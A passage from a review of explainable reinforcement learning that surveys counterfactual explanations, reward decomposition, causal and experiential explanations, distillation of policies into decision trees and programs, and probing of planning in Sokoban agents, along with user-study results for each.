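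RACCER therefore searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the counterfactual. It gives each sequence a penalty:

L = αR + βF + γU

R is the number of actions, scaled between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the policy would take those actions itself. If it would take each of two actions with a probability of 0.8, F is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. U is 1 minus the probability that the policy chooses the wanted action after the sequence. RACCER estimates this probability by simulating the sequence several times. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

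The search builds a tree with the current state at its root and one branch for each possible action. At each step it extends a branch, usually one with a low penalty so far but sometimes one it has rarely tried. After 300 steps, it keeps only the states where the policy would choose the wanted action and returns the one with the lowest penalty.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in a five-by-five grid where an agent has to shoot a dragon and where trees and walls can grow back. RACCER found a counterfactual for 75% of requests, while GANterfactual-RL found one for every request. But all of RACCER's counterfactual states were possible under the rules and led to the requested action. Of GANterfactual-RL's states, 76% were possible and 58% led to the requested action. In most cases where RACCER found nothing, a well-trained agent would never take the requested action.

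Restricting the search to reachable states can also exclude the real reason for an action. If the sheep in the delivery game never move, no sequence of moves leads to the map without a sheep. RACCER could only return a position from which the vehicle turns east, such as a later junction. That helps predict the vehicle's route but does not identify the sheep as the reason for turning north.

In a user study, 58 people saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL and 63 saw counterfactuals from RACCER. For each of two agents, they studied ten situations and then predicted the agent's action in ten others. The RACCER group got 76% right and the GANterfactual-RL group 71%, a small but significant difference. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it cannot show that either kind helped. Participants also judged which of the two agents would finish more cheaply or more quickly. The RACCER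 group got 53% right and the GANterfactual-RL group 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

RACCER's other drawback is speed. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compared it with GANterfactual-RL in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, using a simulated bike-sharing scheme in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. RACCER took 191 seconds per explanation, and a faster variant took 35. GANterfactual-RL needed about 16 hours of training and then took less than a millisecond per explanation, but 18% of the states it generated broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. They did not test the explanations on people.

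### Changing what the agent did earlier

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for earlier actions that would have prevented a failure, rather than for a counterfactual state. After a crash, such a state might show that the car would have been safe in the left lane, which doesn't help if another vehicle was blocking that lane.

In a driving simulator, ACTER takes the last five actions before a crash and makes many slightly altered copies of the sequence. It replays each copy with the original traffic and accepts only those that avoid the crash. Among these, it prefers sequences that differ little from the original, change few actions, change recent actions rather than early ones, and still avoid the crash when other cars behave differently. An evolutionary algorithm combines and mutates the best sequences over several generations. Because these preferences can conflict, ACTER returns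 several sequences, such as one that changes a single action and another that changes more but is safer. It found at least one sequence that avoided the crash in 89% of 247 cases.

In the user study, 60 people learned from ten example crashes. Half saw which action to change and what to do instead, and the other half saw only which action to change. They then judged nine new crashes without explanations. The two groups identified the action to change in 42.6% and 42.2% of cases, respectively, and found a correct alternative in 17.0% and 18.5%. Seeing the alternatives had not helped, but the people who saw them were significantly more confident that they understood the agent.

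*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also looks for alternative actions with better outcomes, in tasks where an action is a quantity, such as how hard to brake.

### Why the studies disagree

The explanations answered some questions more directly than others. In the Space Invaders study, people had to name an object the agent could not see, and the images nearly revealed the answer because the ship never moved in them. Choosing a Pacman agent requires people to work out what the agent pursues and then predict how well this will work. Huber and colleagues note that people often expect the agent that survives longest to score the most, but blue ghosts are worth so many points that an aggressive agent can do better.

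ACTER's participants also had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, which involved several moving cars and a chain of earlier actions. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that this was too complex for people without expertise. RACCER's participants faced new situations too, but on a small grid with simple rules. The comparison groups also mattered. Olson's participants started with videos that revealed almost nothing about the flaw, while ACTER's comparison group already knew which action to change, so the full explanation had less to add.

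Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained agents to make coffee in a simple, unchanging game world, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents failed. The agents learn a world model, which predicts the next scene from the current scene and an action. Singh and colleagues added a reverse model, which takes the action a user wanted and the scene it would lead to, and generates the previous scene, in which the agent would have taken that action.

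Seventy people watched four failures and had to identify the object and what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. Those who also saw the generated scenes were right 65% of the time, and the rest 27%. As in the Space Invaders study, the explanation was about the same case people were asked about. The agents had encountered only one layout, so the images probably showed the kitchen before the change, and people could look for the difference.

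People who saw the generated scenes also gave significantly higher trust ratings, even though everyone had watched the agent fail four times. One questionnaire item was about whether people were wary of "the tool", so some may have been rating the explanations rather than the agent.

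## Explaining an action by its expected rewards and consequences

A counterfactual image can show that the vehicle would turn east if the sheep were gone, but not how much the sheep matters compared with the coins or the longer drive. Researchers show this by breaking the agent's expected reward into parts or describing the events that lead to that reward. Most of these methods need information that an ordinary trained agent does not have.

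### Splitting the expected reward by type

The reward in the delivery game is the sum of separate rewards for moves, coins, deliveries and collisions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) train agents to learn a separate Q-value for each of these four types. The four Q-values add up to the ordinary Q-value, and the agent still picks the action with the highest total.

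Suppose the vehicle is five moves from the goal and a coin is one cell away in the opposite direction. The vehicle can drive straight to the goal or fetch the coin first, which makes the trip seven moves long.

| | Moves | Coins | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | −5 | 0 | +50 | 45 |
| Coin first | −7 | +1 | +50 | 44 |
| Difference | +2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The direct route scores 2 higher on moves and 1 lower on coins. Juozapaitis and colleagues show such differences in a bar chart, with one bar per reward type.

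Such a chart becomes crowded when there are many types. An agent for the game Dota 2, for example, had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. If d is the total size of all the disadvantages, then

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d

The second part shows why every advantage in that set is necessary. If v is the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member, then

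MSX⁻ = the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size is greater than v

Here d is 1, and the advantage of 2 on moves outweighs it. Without that advantage, v is 0, so MSX⁻ contains the coin. The explanation is that saving two moves outweighs missing one coin. Delivery is left out because it is the same either way.

At the junction, the vehicle that hits the sheep one time in ten gains 5 on deliveries, 5 on collisions and 2 on coins by going north, and loses 4.1 on moves. Either 5 alone outweighs the 4.1, so a minimal sufficient explanation needs only one of them and correctly omits the coins. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties by lexicographic order. If that means alphabetical order, the explanation mentions collisions and omits deliveries. If the designers had named the collision reward "sheep", it would mention deliveries and omit collisions instead. A minimal sufficient explanation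 therefore proves that one action scores higher, but it can omit an equally important reason.

The separate Q-values must also describe the same policy. An earlier method trained each one as if the agent cared only about that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this method on a grid with gold and a treasure that ended the game. Beside the treasure, one Q-value was based on the agent going for the gold next, and another on it going for the treasure. Their sum included both rewards, so any move that kept the game going scored higher than taking the treasure, and the agent pushed against a wall until time ran out.

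Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every type using the action with the highest total, a⁺, in the next state s′:

target for Q_c(s, a) = r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

Here r_c is the reward of type c for the current move. They proved that this converges to the correct Q-value for every type when the values are kept in a table. There is no such proof for neural networks, but their errors fell almost to zero on the small grid.

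The breakdown also exposed faults in agents learning to land a simulated spacecraft. The game's designers had added "shaping" rewards for progress, such as slowing down or getting closer to the landing pad. Near the ground, where the penalty for crashing should have mattered most, the shaping rewards determined the agent's choices. In agents trained with the earlier method, some Q-values for penalties were large and positive, although a penalty's true value cannot be positive. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to small errors early in training that later updates had amplified.

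### Splitting it by time

Breaking rewards down by type does not show when they will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, have the network output, for each action, the expected reward at each of the next N steps and one figure for all rewards after that. These numbers add up to the Q-value, so the agent can choose its actions as before. In training, the target is the reward the agent has just received, followed by the network's own numbers for the next state, discounted and moved along one place.

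In their example, a drone can fly down past four coins worth 1 point each or up to a chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. The lists of discounted rewards at each step are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down and 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up. These lists show that both routes earn 4 points before discounting and that the drone flies down because the coins come sooner.

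The same method would reveal the danger on the road east from the junction, where the list is −1, −1, −6, +44.1. The −6 shows the danger, but it is an average, so a guaranteed penalty of 6 would look the same as a one-in-ten chance of hitting a sheep. Ruggeri and colleagues predict when particular outcomes will occur, for both the best action and worse ones. If collisions were among those outcomes, their method would show a 10% chance of a collision on the third move.

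Towers and colleagues also combined their lists with saliency maps. In the video game Breakout, the ball mattered most for the reward expected at the next step, while the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. They did not test any of these explanations on people.

### Showing where the rejected action leads

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) show people what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, rather than only the reward it expected. They adapt Amitai and Amir's method for comparing two policies so that it can explain a single agent. They force the agent to take its second-best action, then let it follow its own policy again. A video shows the resulting path alongside the one the agent actually took. Because the agent can sometimes undo the forced action immediately, they rank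 moments by where the two paths end, as the earlier method does.

They tested this on simulated motorway drivers with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. In the first study, 115 people judged which of two rewards mattered more to each driver. They got 31% right with ordinary clips, 42% with videos of both paths, 45% with bars showing the expected reward of each type, and 64% with the videos and bars together, which was significantly better than any of the other three. In earlier work, reward bars also helped when combined with saliency maps (in a study of 124 people) and when added to policy summaries.

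In a second study, 49 people tried all three explanations and again did best with the combination. They always saw it last, so practice may have helped. More than half liked it least. Neither study found significant differences in satisfaction or confidence.

### Following a chain of causes

People often explain an action by the events it is supposed to bring about. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, generate such explanations for an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. They draw a graph by hand, with variables such as the number of workers, supply depots, barracks and army units. Each arrow shows that one variable affects another when the agent takes a particular action. While the agent trains, a program uses the agent's experience to fit an equation for each arrow. One equation, for example, estimates how the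 number of workers affects the number of depots when the agent builds a depot.

To answer "Why build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the variables that earn reward, in this case from depots to army units to destroyed enemy units and buildings. It gives only the first and last links of a longer chain to keep the answer short. To answer "Why not build barracks?", it compares the chains for the two actions and reports where they differ. In one example, the agent has one depot but the equations give three as the best number, so the program answers that the agent needs more depots to destroy more of the enemy's forces.

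Madumal and colleagues checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% for a walking robot. Even accurate equations describe how the game works, not how the network chooses actions. An agent that built a depot at random would get much the same explanation, because the explanation starts from the action rather than the agent's reasons for it.

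In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object that tying arrows to actions is uninformative in games where each kind of unit has a fixed role. An arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base shows viewers only what they can already see by watching. Their method learns the graph from recorded games. For each pair of variables, it estimates how much changing one affects the other while the rest stay the same, and draws an arrow if the 95% interval for the effect excludes zero. Experts still choose the variables, and if they leave out one that influences two others, the method may mistakenly draw an arrow between those two.

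### Comparing two routes

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, do without a causal graph. They train an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward or penalty. It learns from the agent's experience but does not affect the agent's choices:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′), taken over all next actions a′

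The formula ignores the sign of the reward, so a penalty counts as a strong influence. With a discount factor of 0.5, the sheep's influence is 50 for the move that hits it and 25 for the move before. When a user asks why the agent didn't go another way, the program simulates both routes and compares each source's average influence along them. It might answer that the other route passes close to dangerous obstacles and that the chosen one "feels safer".

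Each predictor assumes that the next moves will head for its own source, even if that source is a sheep, so these influences are not expected rewards. A vehicle that always steers safely past the sheep would therefore get a high score for danger. Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked the predictors by subtracting negative influences from positive ones and choosing the action with the highest result. The chosen action matched the agent's 72% of the time on a small grid, and more often where the influences were strong.

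Singh and colleagues also use generated scenes to answer questions about an action the user wanted. The reverse model that generates these scenes learns from the agent's stored experience, played in reverse order, so its images are reliable only for situations similar to those in training.

### What people understood, liked and trusted

Madumal and colleagues assigned 120 people to four groups. All watched clips of the StarCraft II agent, and three groups could ask for explanations. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, with 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know". People given causal explanations averaged 10.9 out of 16, significantly more than the 8.5 averaged by those given none. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8. People whose explanations only listed the variables an action was likely to increase averaged 9.0, which was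 also significantly below the causal group. Those given a more detailed version of the causal explanations averaged 10.2, which was not significantly better than the group with no explanations.

In the study by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on a grid with coloured obstacles. Everyone got the first attempt wrong, because the researchers decided which obstacles were dangerous only after people had answered. On the next two attempts, 86% of those who saw influence explanations were right both times, compared with 67% of those who saw average Q-values, 63% of those who saw a map of values and 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between influence explanations and no explanation was significant. The influence explanations also named the dangerous obstacles, which was most of what people needed to know.

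In Singh and colleagues' study, 70 people had to find the cause of a failure rather than predict an action. The generated scenes helped in all four cases, but much less when the cause was the removal of an object the agent did not need. With the scenes, 27% identified that cause, compared with 3% without them. In the other cases, 62% to 86% identified the cause with the scenes.

Participants were generally more satisfied with the new explanations. Madumal and colleagues' participants found causal explanations significantly more satisfying, complete and detailed than lists of variables, but did not report significantly better understanding. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' participants found influence explanations significantly easier to understand than average Q-values or the map of values. Singh and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the generated scenes and reported less mental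 effort, although they took about as long.

In Madumal and colleagues' study, however, causal explanations did not significantly change people's trust in the StarCraft II agent, measured by how confident they were in it and how predictable, reliable and safe they thought it was, although the paper's abstract lists trust among the measures that improved. They suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case unchanged trust could be appropriate. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' study, influence explanations had the highest average on every item except whether the explanations helped people judge when to trust the agent. Trust rose significantly only in Singh and colleagues' study, where the agent failed every time.

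### What a trained agent may lack

Developers can split rewards by type only if the reward has meaningful parts, and a reward model fitted to preference labels often outputs only a single score. If the reward is written as code, a language model can split it into named components, as in *TalkToAgent* (2025). Developers still need to estimate how much of each component the policy will receive in future.

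To split rewards by time, Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents, which took about seven hours on one graphics processor. The new agents scored about as well as the originals, but because they are copies, their predictions may not hold for the original agents in every situation. Influence predictors need the agent's experience from training and a way to simulate both routes, while Singh and colleagues' method needs an agent that learned a world model.

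In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove that the future states an agent expects can't always be recovered from its Q-values alone, since equally good routes have the same Q-value. They therefore record, during learning, how often the agent expects to visit each state. With a table of values, multiplying these expected visits by the rewards gives exactly the Q-values. With neural networks the match is only approximate, and the method works best in small environments.

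Developers can also run the trained policy in a simulator, but this shows what will happen rather than what the agent learned to expect. One of Yau and colleagues' blackjack agents had trained on a small, fixed set of experience and overestimated the risk of going over 21, so it stopped drawing cards too early. The expected visits revealed this overestimate, whereas a simulation would have shown the true odds.

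*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies an agent without retraining it, by editing one thing in a state and measuring how the network's estimate of the state's value changes. The agent plays Crafter, a game in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 96% of cases, the network gave a higher value to having both the diamond and the pickaxe than to having only one or neither, which suggests that it had learned this rule.

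They also found that the estimated value fell as the agent collected more items, because the game rewards each achievement only once. The agent ended 69% of games by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, while losing health reduced its reward. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped this behavior and improved results on the two hardest tasks.

This method requires states that researchers can edit precisely and experts who can say which state should be worth more. It tests the value estimates, which this kind of agent uses to improve its policy during training but not to choose its actions. The network may therefore value a diamond correctly even if the agent fails to collect it.

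## Replacing the network with readable rules, or finding concepts inside it

Developers can also train a simpler policy to imitate the network, or look inside the network for the concepts and plans it uses. A short set of rules can perform as well as a network when the task has few inputs, but harder tasks may need rules that are too long to read. Researchers have found plans inside networks that control what an agent does, but most of these findings come from a single puzzle game.

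### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that leads to an action. A tree for the delivery vehicle might test whether a sheep is on the shorter road and, if so, send the vehicle down the longer one. Training a tree to imitate a network is a form of distillation, and the resulting tree is a surrogate policy.

A tree fitted only to recordings of the network's driving will sometimes choose differently from the network. One wrong turn may take the vehicle down streets the network never used, where the tree has no examples to copy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents an algorithm called VIPER that addresses this problem by collecting training examples while the tree drives.

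VIPER starts by recording the network's runs and fitting a first decision tree to them. That tree then chooses the actions, and VIPER records what the network would have done in every state the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

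Some mistakes matter more than others. Using the network's values, the cost of the tree's choice in a state is

cost = V(s) − Q(s, tree's action)

Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these costs over a trip is exactly the reward lost by using the tree instead of the network. VIPER can't know the tree's choice before fitting it, so it weights each state by the highest possible cost:

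w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this weight equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips, and errors in the Q-values distort both in the same way. VIPER draws training examples in proportion to their weights, so it is about 50 times as likely to draw the state beside the sheep, which scored 99, as the one in open ground, which scored 2.

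Bastani and colleagues show why simple agreement is a poor target by constructing a game with two imitators. One differs from the best policy in a single state and earns nothing, while the other differs in almost every state and earns nearly the maximum. They also prove a limit on how much reward an imitator trained with their weighting can lose, but the proof does not cover decision trees.

### How large the trees become

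Bastani and colleagues distilled networks for four tasks. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Another task is a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and half-cheetah uses a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
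| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Each node is either a test or a final action, so the Pong tree contains 384 tests. Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score. A tree of 127 nodes was enough for 20 of the 21 points, so getting the last point required a tree six times as large.

These trees received a few meaningful numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the screen image. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires. For some policies, no tree of reasonable size is a good approximation, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees distilled from them perform badly.

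Small trees can be checked for faults that test games miss. The tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in test games, but Bastani and colleagues then ran a solver, a program that searches all possible situations for one that breaks a stated condition. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. They added one rule at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

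The original network did not have this fault, and Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it had others. The proof is valuable if the tree replaces the network. If the network keeps playing, the tree only explains it, and the explanation is misleading wherever the two choose different actions.

### Programs and rules

A tree can be rewritten as a list of if-then rules, one for each path to an action. A program can be shorter than a tree because it can do arithmetic. For example, it can test directly whether the ball is higher than the paddle, while an ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold and needs many tests to approximate this. Rules in first-order logic can refer to any object of a kind, so one rule about sheep could cover a map with any number of sheep.

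Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, train a network and then search for a program that imitates it as closely as possible. In a car-racing simulator, some programs drove more smoothly than the networks and adapted more easily to conditions that were not in the training. But Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperformed these programs even on cart-pole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines programs and decision trees, with tests that can involve several features at once. The resulting programs matched the original networks' performance, and people could edit them.

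### Measuring readability without readers

Researchers often call a policy readable because it is a tree or has few nodes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measures that apply to any kind of policy. They rewrite each policy as a plain Python program that does its calculations one at a time, without operations on whole lists of numbers. They use the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

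No tree in Bastani and colleagues' size comparison was more than 16 levels deep, so a person could find the Pong tree's action in a given state with at most 16 tests. Understanding everything the tree might do would mean reading all 384 of its tests. Whether a tree is too large therefore depends on whether the reader wants to follow one decision or check the whole policy.

Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. When they measured readability by time, trees were more readable than small networks, which fits earlier studies with people. Small networks were sometimes more readable when the measure was size. The best compromise between readability and reward also varied by task, with a tree best in Pong and a small network best in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. In LunarLander, policies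 could become more readable up to a point without losing reward.

None of the policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, whose state consists of 180 numbers, but some fairly readable ones solved Pong, whose state has 20. In a statistical model that predicted the time measure from features of each task, the number of inputs was by far the most important feature.

In the experiments, imitators also did better on the control and robot tasks when they acted during training than when they only copied recordings of the original policy.

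Kohler and colleagues did not test the measures on people. The measures also don't account for what the inputs mean, so a program that compares "feature 13" with a threshold scores no worse than one that compares the distance to a sheep.

### A tree built on unnamed features

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distil policies that play from the screen image. A neural network first compresses the image into 16 numbers. The researchers record 1,000 games played by the original policy and fit three kinds of surrogate to its actions: a decision tree, linear regression and logistic regression. They also calculate how much each of the 16 numbers contributed to the original policy's decisions, but do not use this to fit the surrogates.

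In Ms. Pacman, the trees scored about as well as two of the original agents. The third agent took the same action throughout, so copying it was trivial. Results varied more in LunarLander, where the tree for one agent chose the same action in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the agent's reward. Logistic regression agreed with that agent in 73% of states and earned 198% of its reward. As in Bastani and colleagues' constructed game, the surrogate that agreed more often performed worse. ReShap trains only on states the original policy visits and weights them equally, so it lacks both of VIPER's protections against mistakes that lose a lot of reward.

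The LunarLander trees are easy to interpret because their inputs are physical quantities. On one path, the main engine fires when the craft is falling quickly and is not rotating much to one side. The Ms. Pacman tree, however, starts by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 represents. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They print only three levels of tests for each tree, although the performance figures come from the full trees.

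In their user study, the researchers asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose in four Ms. Pacman situations. They recorded the participants' answers and response times, then asked them to rate their overall trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers conclude that ReShap preserves comprehension and trust, but the study is weak evidence for either. People can answer correctly by comparing numbers with thresholds, without understanding the agent's behaviour. The questions also don't seem to match the tree, because they list values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree cannot be used without feature 13.

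The trust ratings do not show whether trust was calibrated. Everyone rated the same tree once, so we cannot compare ratings of a good agent and a bad one, or of situations the tree handles well and badly. A high average could mean that people recognised a competent policy, or that they trust anything that looks like a set of rules. Qian and colleagues also describe a "trust calibration" task in which people rate clips of the original agent and the tree. Since the two performed about equally well, equal ratings would not show whether trust was calibrated either.

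### Testing for a concept inside the network

Researchers can also keep the network and look for a concept in its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a state. They record the activations in many states, label each state with the concept, such as "sheep nearby", and train a simple model, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe uses only weighted sums, so it has little capacity to compute the label on its own.

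A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it to choose actions. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, explains that to test this, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. It also warns against relying on one kind of change, because the effect may come from disrupting the network in some other way. For the delivery vehicle, researchers could alter the activations to indicate a sheep on an empty road. If the vehicle then took the other road, and equally large random changes had no such effect, this would be good evidence that the network uses the concept.

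### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent with no built-in model of the game had still learned to plan.

Each layer of the agent's network stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict from these numbers whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. A second probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. Both did far better than probes that were given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers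 made the agent wait before moving, which gave the network more time to compute.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They changed the activations to indicate that it would never use the squares on the short route, and that it would set off along the long one. They did this by adding the probe's own weights to the activations:

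new activations = old activations + probe's weights for the desired prediction

The tests used 200 puzzles in which the agent had to walk a different route and 200 in which it had to push a box along a different route. Depending on the layer changed, the agent solved the walking puzzles by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. For the box puzzles, the rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32%.

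Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on ordinary hard puzzles. They trained several probes and measured how often changing the activations led to the intended action. The prediction score below is F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Its maximum is 100.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Intended change in action |
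|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The "next box" probe predicted fairly well, but changing what it read had almost no effect. The results for boxes were better than they look because the agent often resisted pushes that would have left a box stuck. Counting success in any direction that did not leave a box stuck raised the success rate to 82.5%.

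Changing the activations for the agent's own direction had a strong effect in Bush and colleagues' puzzles but hardly any here. The two experiments changed the activations in different ways and used different puzzles. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the activations for the agent's direction affect its action only when it is not pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' walking puzzles, the agent had no box to push on the tested routes.

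The 2025 study also found the plan without probes. The network stores 96 numbers per square across its three layers, and 59 of them directly represent future moves. Erasing these 59 reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger drop was not just because more numbers were erased.

The network builds routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, and stronger routes suppress weaker ones. This may explain why the agent revises its plans even though the 2024 study found no sign that it scores several plans and picks the best. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to make the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. The agent then solved a 40-by-40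 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The researchers found similar structures in four other networks trained on the same game.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The Sokoban researchers chose concepts they already understood. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not know. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

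They represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations, and look for the simplest direction that satisfies a set of conditions:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that the conditions for the concept hold

Here v is a list of weights, one per activation, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Minimising this sum sets many weights to zero. The method uses both the network and the sequences of moves AlphaZero searches, so it can find ideas that unfold over several moves.

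Schut and colleagues then kept only the concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and that helped another AI program solve related positions. They chose chess positions to illustrate each concept. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the attack is taking place, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to move its pieces to the other side.

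Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and then tried again with the concepts in mind. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. The study compared them with their own earlier results, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans.

The concepts had no names or verbal descriptions, so Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters to work out each one from examples. Less expert players might see only a series of surprising moves. The grandmasters' improvement shows that people could learn something useful from the positions, but not that AlphaZero chose its moves because of those concepts. Testing that would require changing the activations, as in the Sokoban studies.

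### What experts gain and what developers pay

A readable tree lets a domain expert check a rule against their own knowledge and change it, as Bastani and colleagues did in Pong. The expert has to recognise the tree's inputs, so developers who start with camera images must build a reliable way of extracting such inputs. VIPER also has to run half-trained trees that make mistakes, so it usually needs a simulator. Distillation can take little computing, and Kohler and colleagues gave each experiment at most four hours on ordinary processors.

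A probe could show an expert what an agent plans to do while there is still time to intervene. In the 2024 Sokoban study, the box probe predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but the study did not test whether seeing these plans helps people. Experts may also be able to learn from concepts extracted from an agent that performs better than they do.

The developer needs access to the network's activations, a good guess about which concepts to look for, and test situations where a changed plan would visibly change behaviour. In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 numbers by hand and could not interpret 21.

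AI systems can now do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned. The agents had no access to the internet or to Bush and colleagues' paper. Over three runs, they reproduced an average of 76% of the paper's 11 main findings. They were better at building probes than at using them to change the network's behaviour, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. Two other AI research systems reproduced only 6% to 19% of the findings, apparently because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe for early on.

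## Checking that the explanation describes the policy

The Sokoban researchers tested their interpretation of the network by changing its activations and watching where the agent went. Developers can check most explanations in a similar way before a user sees them. They use the explanation to predict how the agent will behave after a change to the game or the network, then make the change and compare the agent's behaviour with the prediction.

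Two altered maps, one without the sheep and one without the coins, are enough to refute the bystander's belief that the delivery vehicle went north for the coins.

### How researchers used saliency maps

Few researchers had run such tests when *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for reinforcement learning. Eleven of the papers used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental evidence. For one, the researchers had just collected maps from more games, and for the other two they had altered the picture to see how the agent responded.

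Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is unclear what experiment could show a misunderstanding. Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers state which objects are highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result.

### Moving the bricks, the score and the enemies

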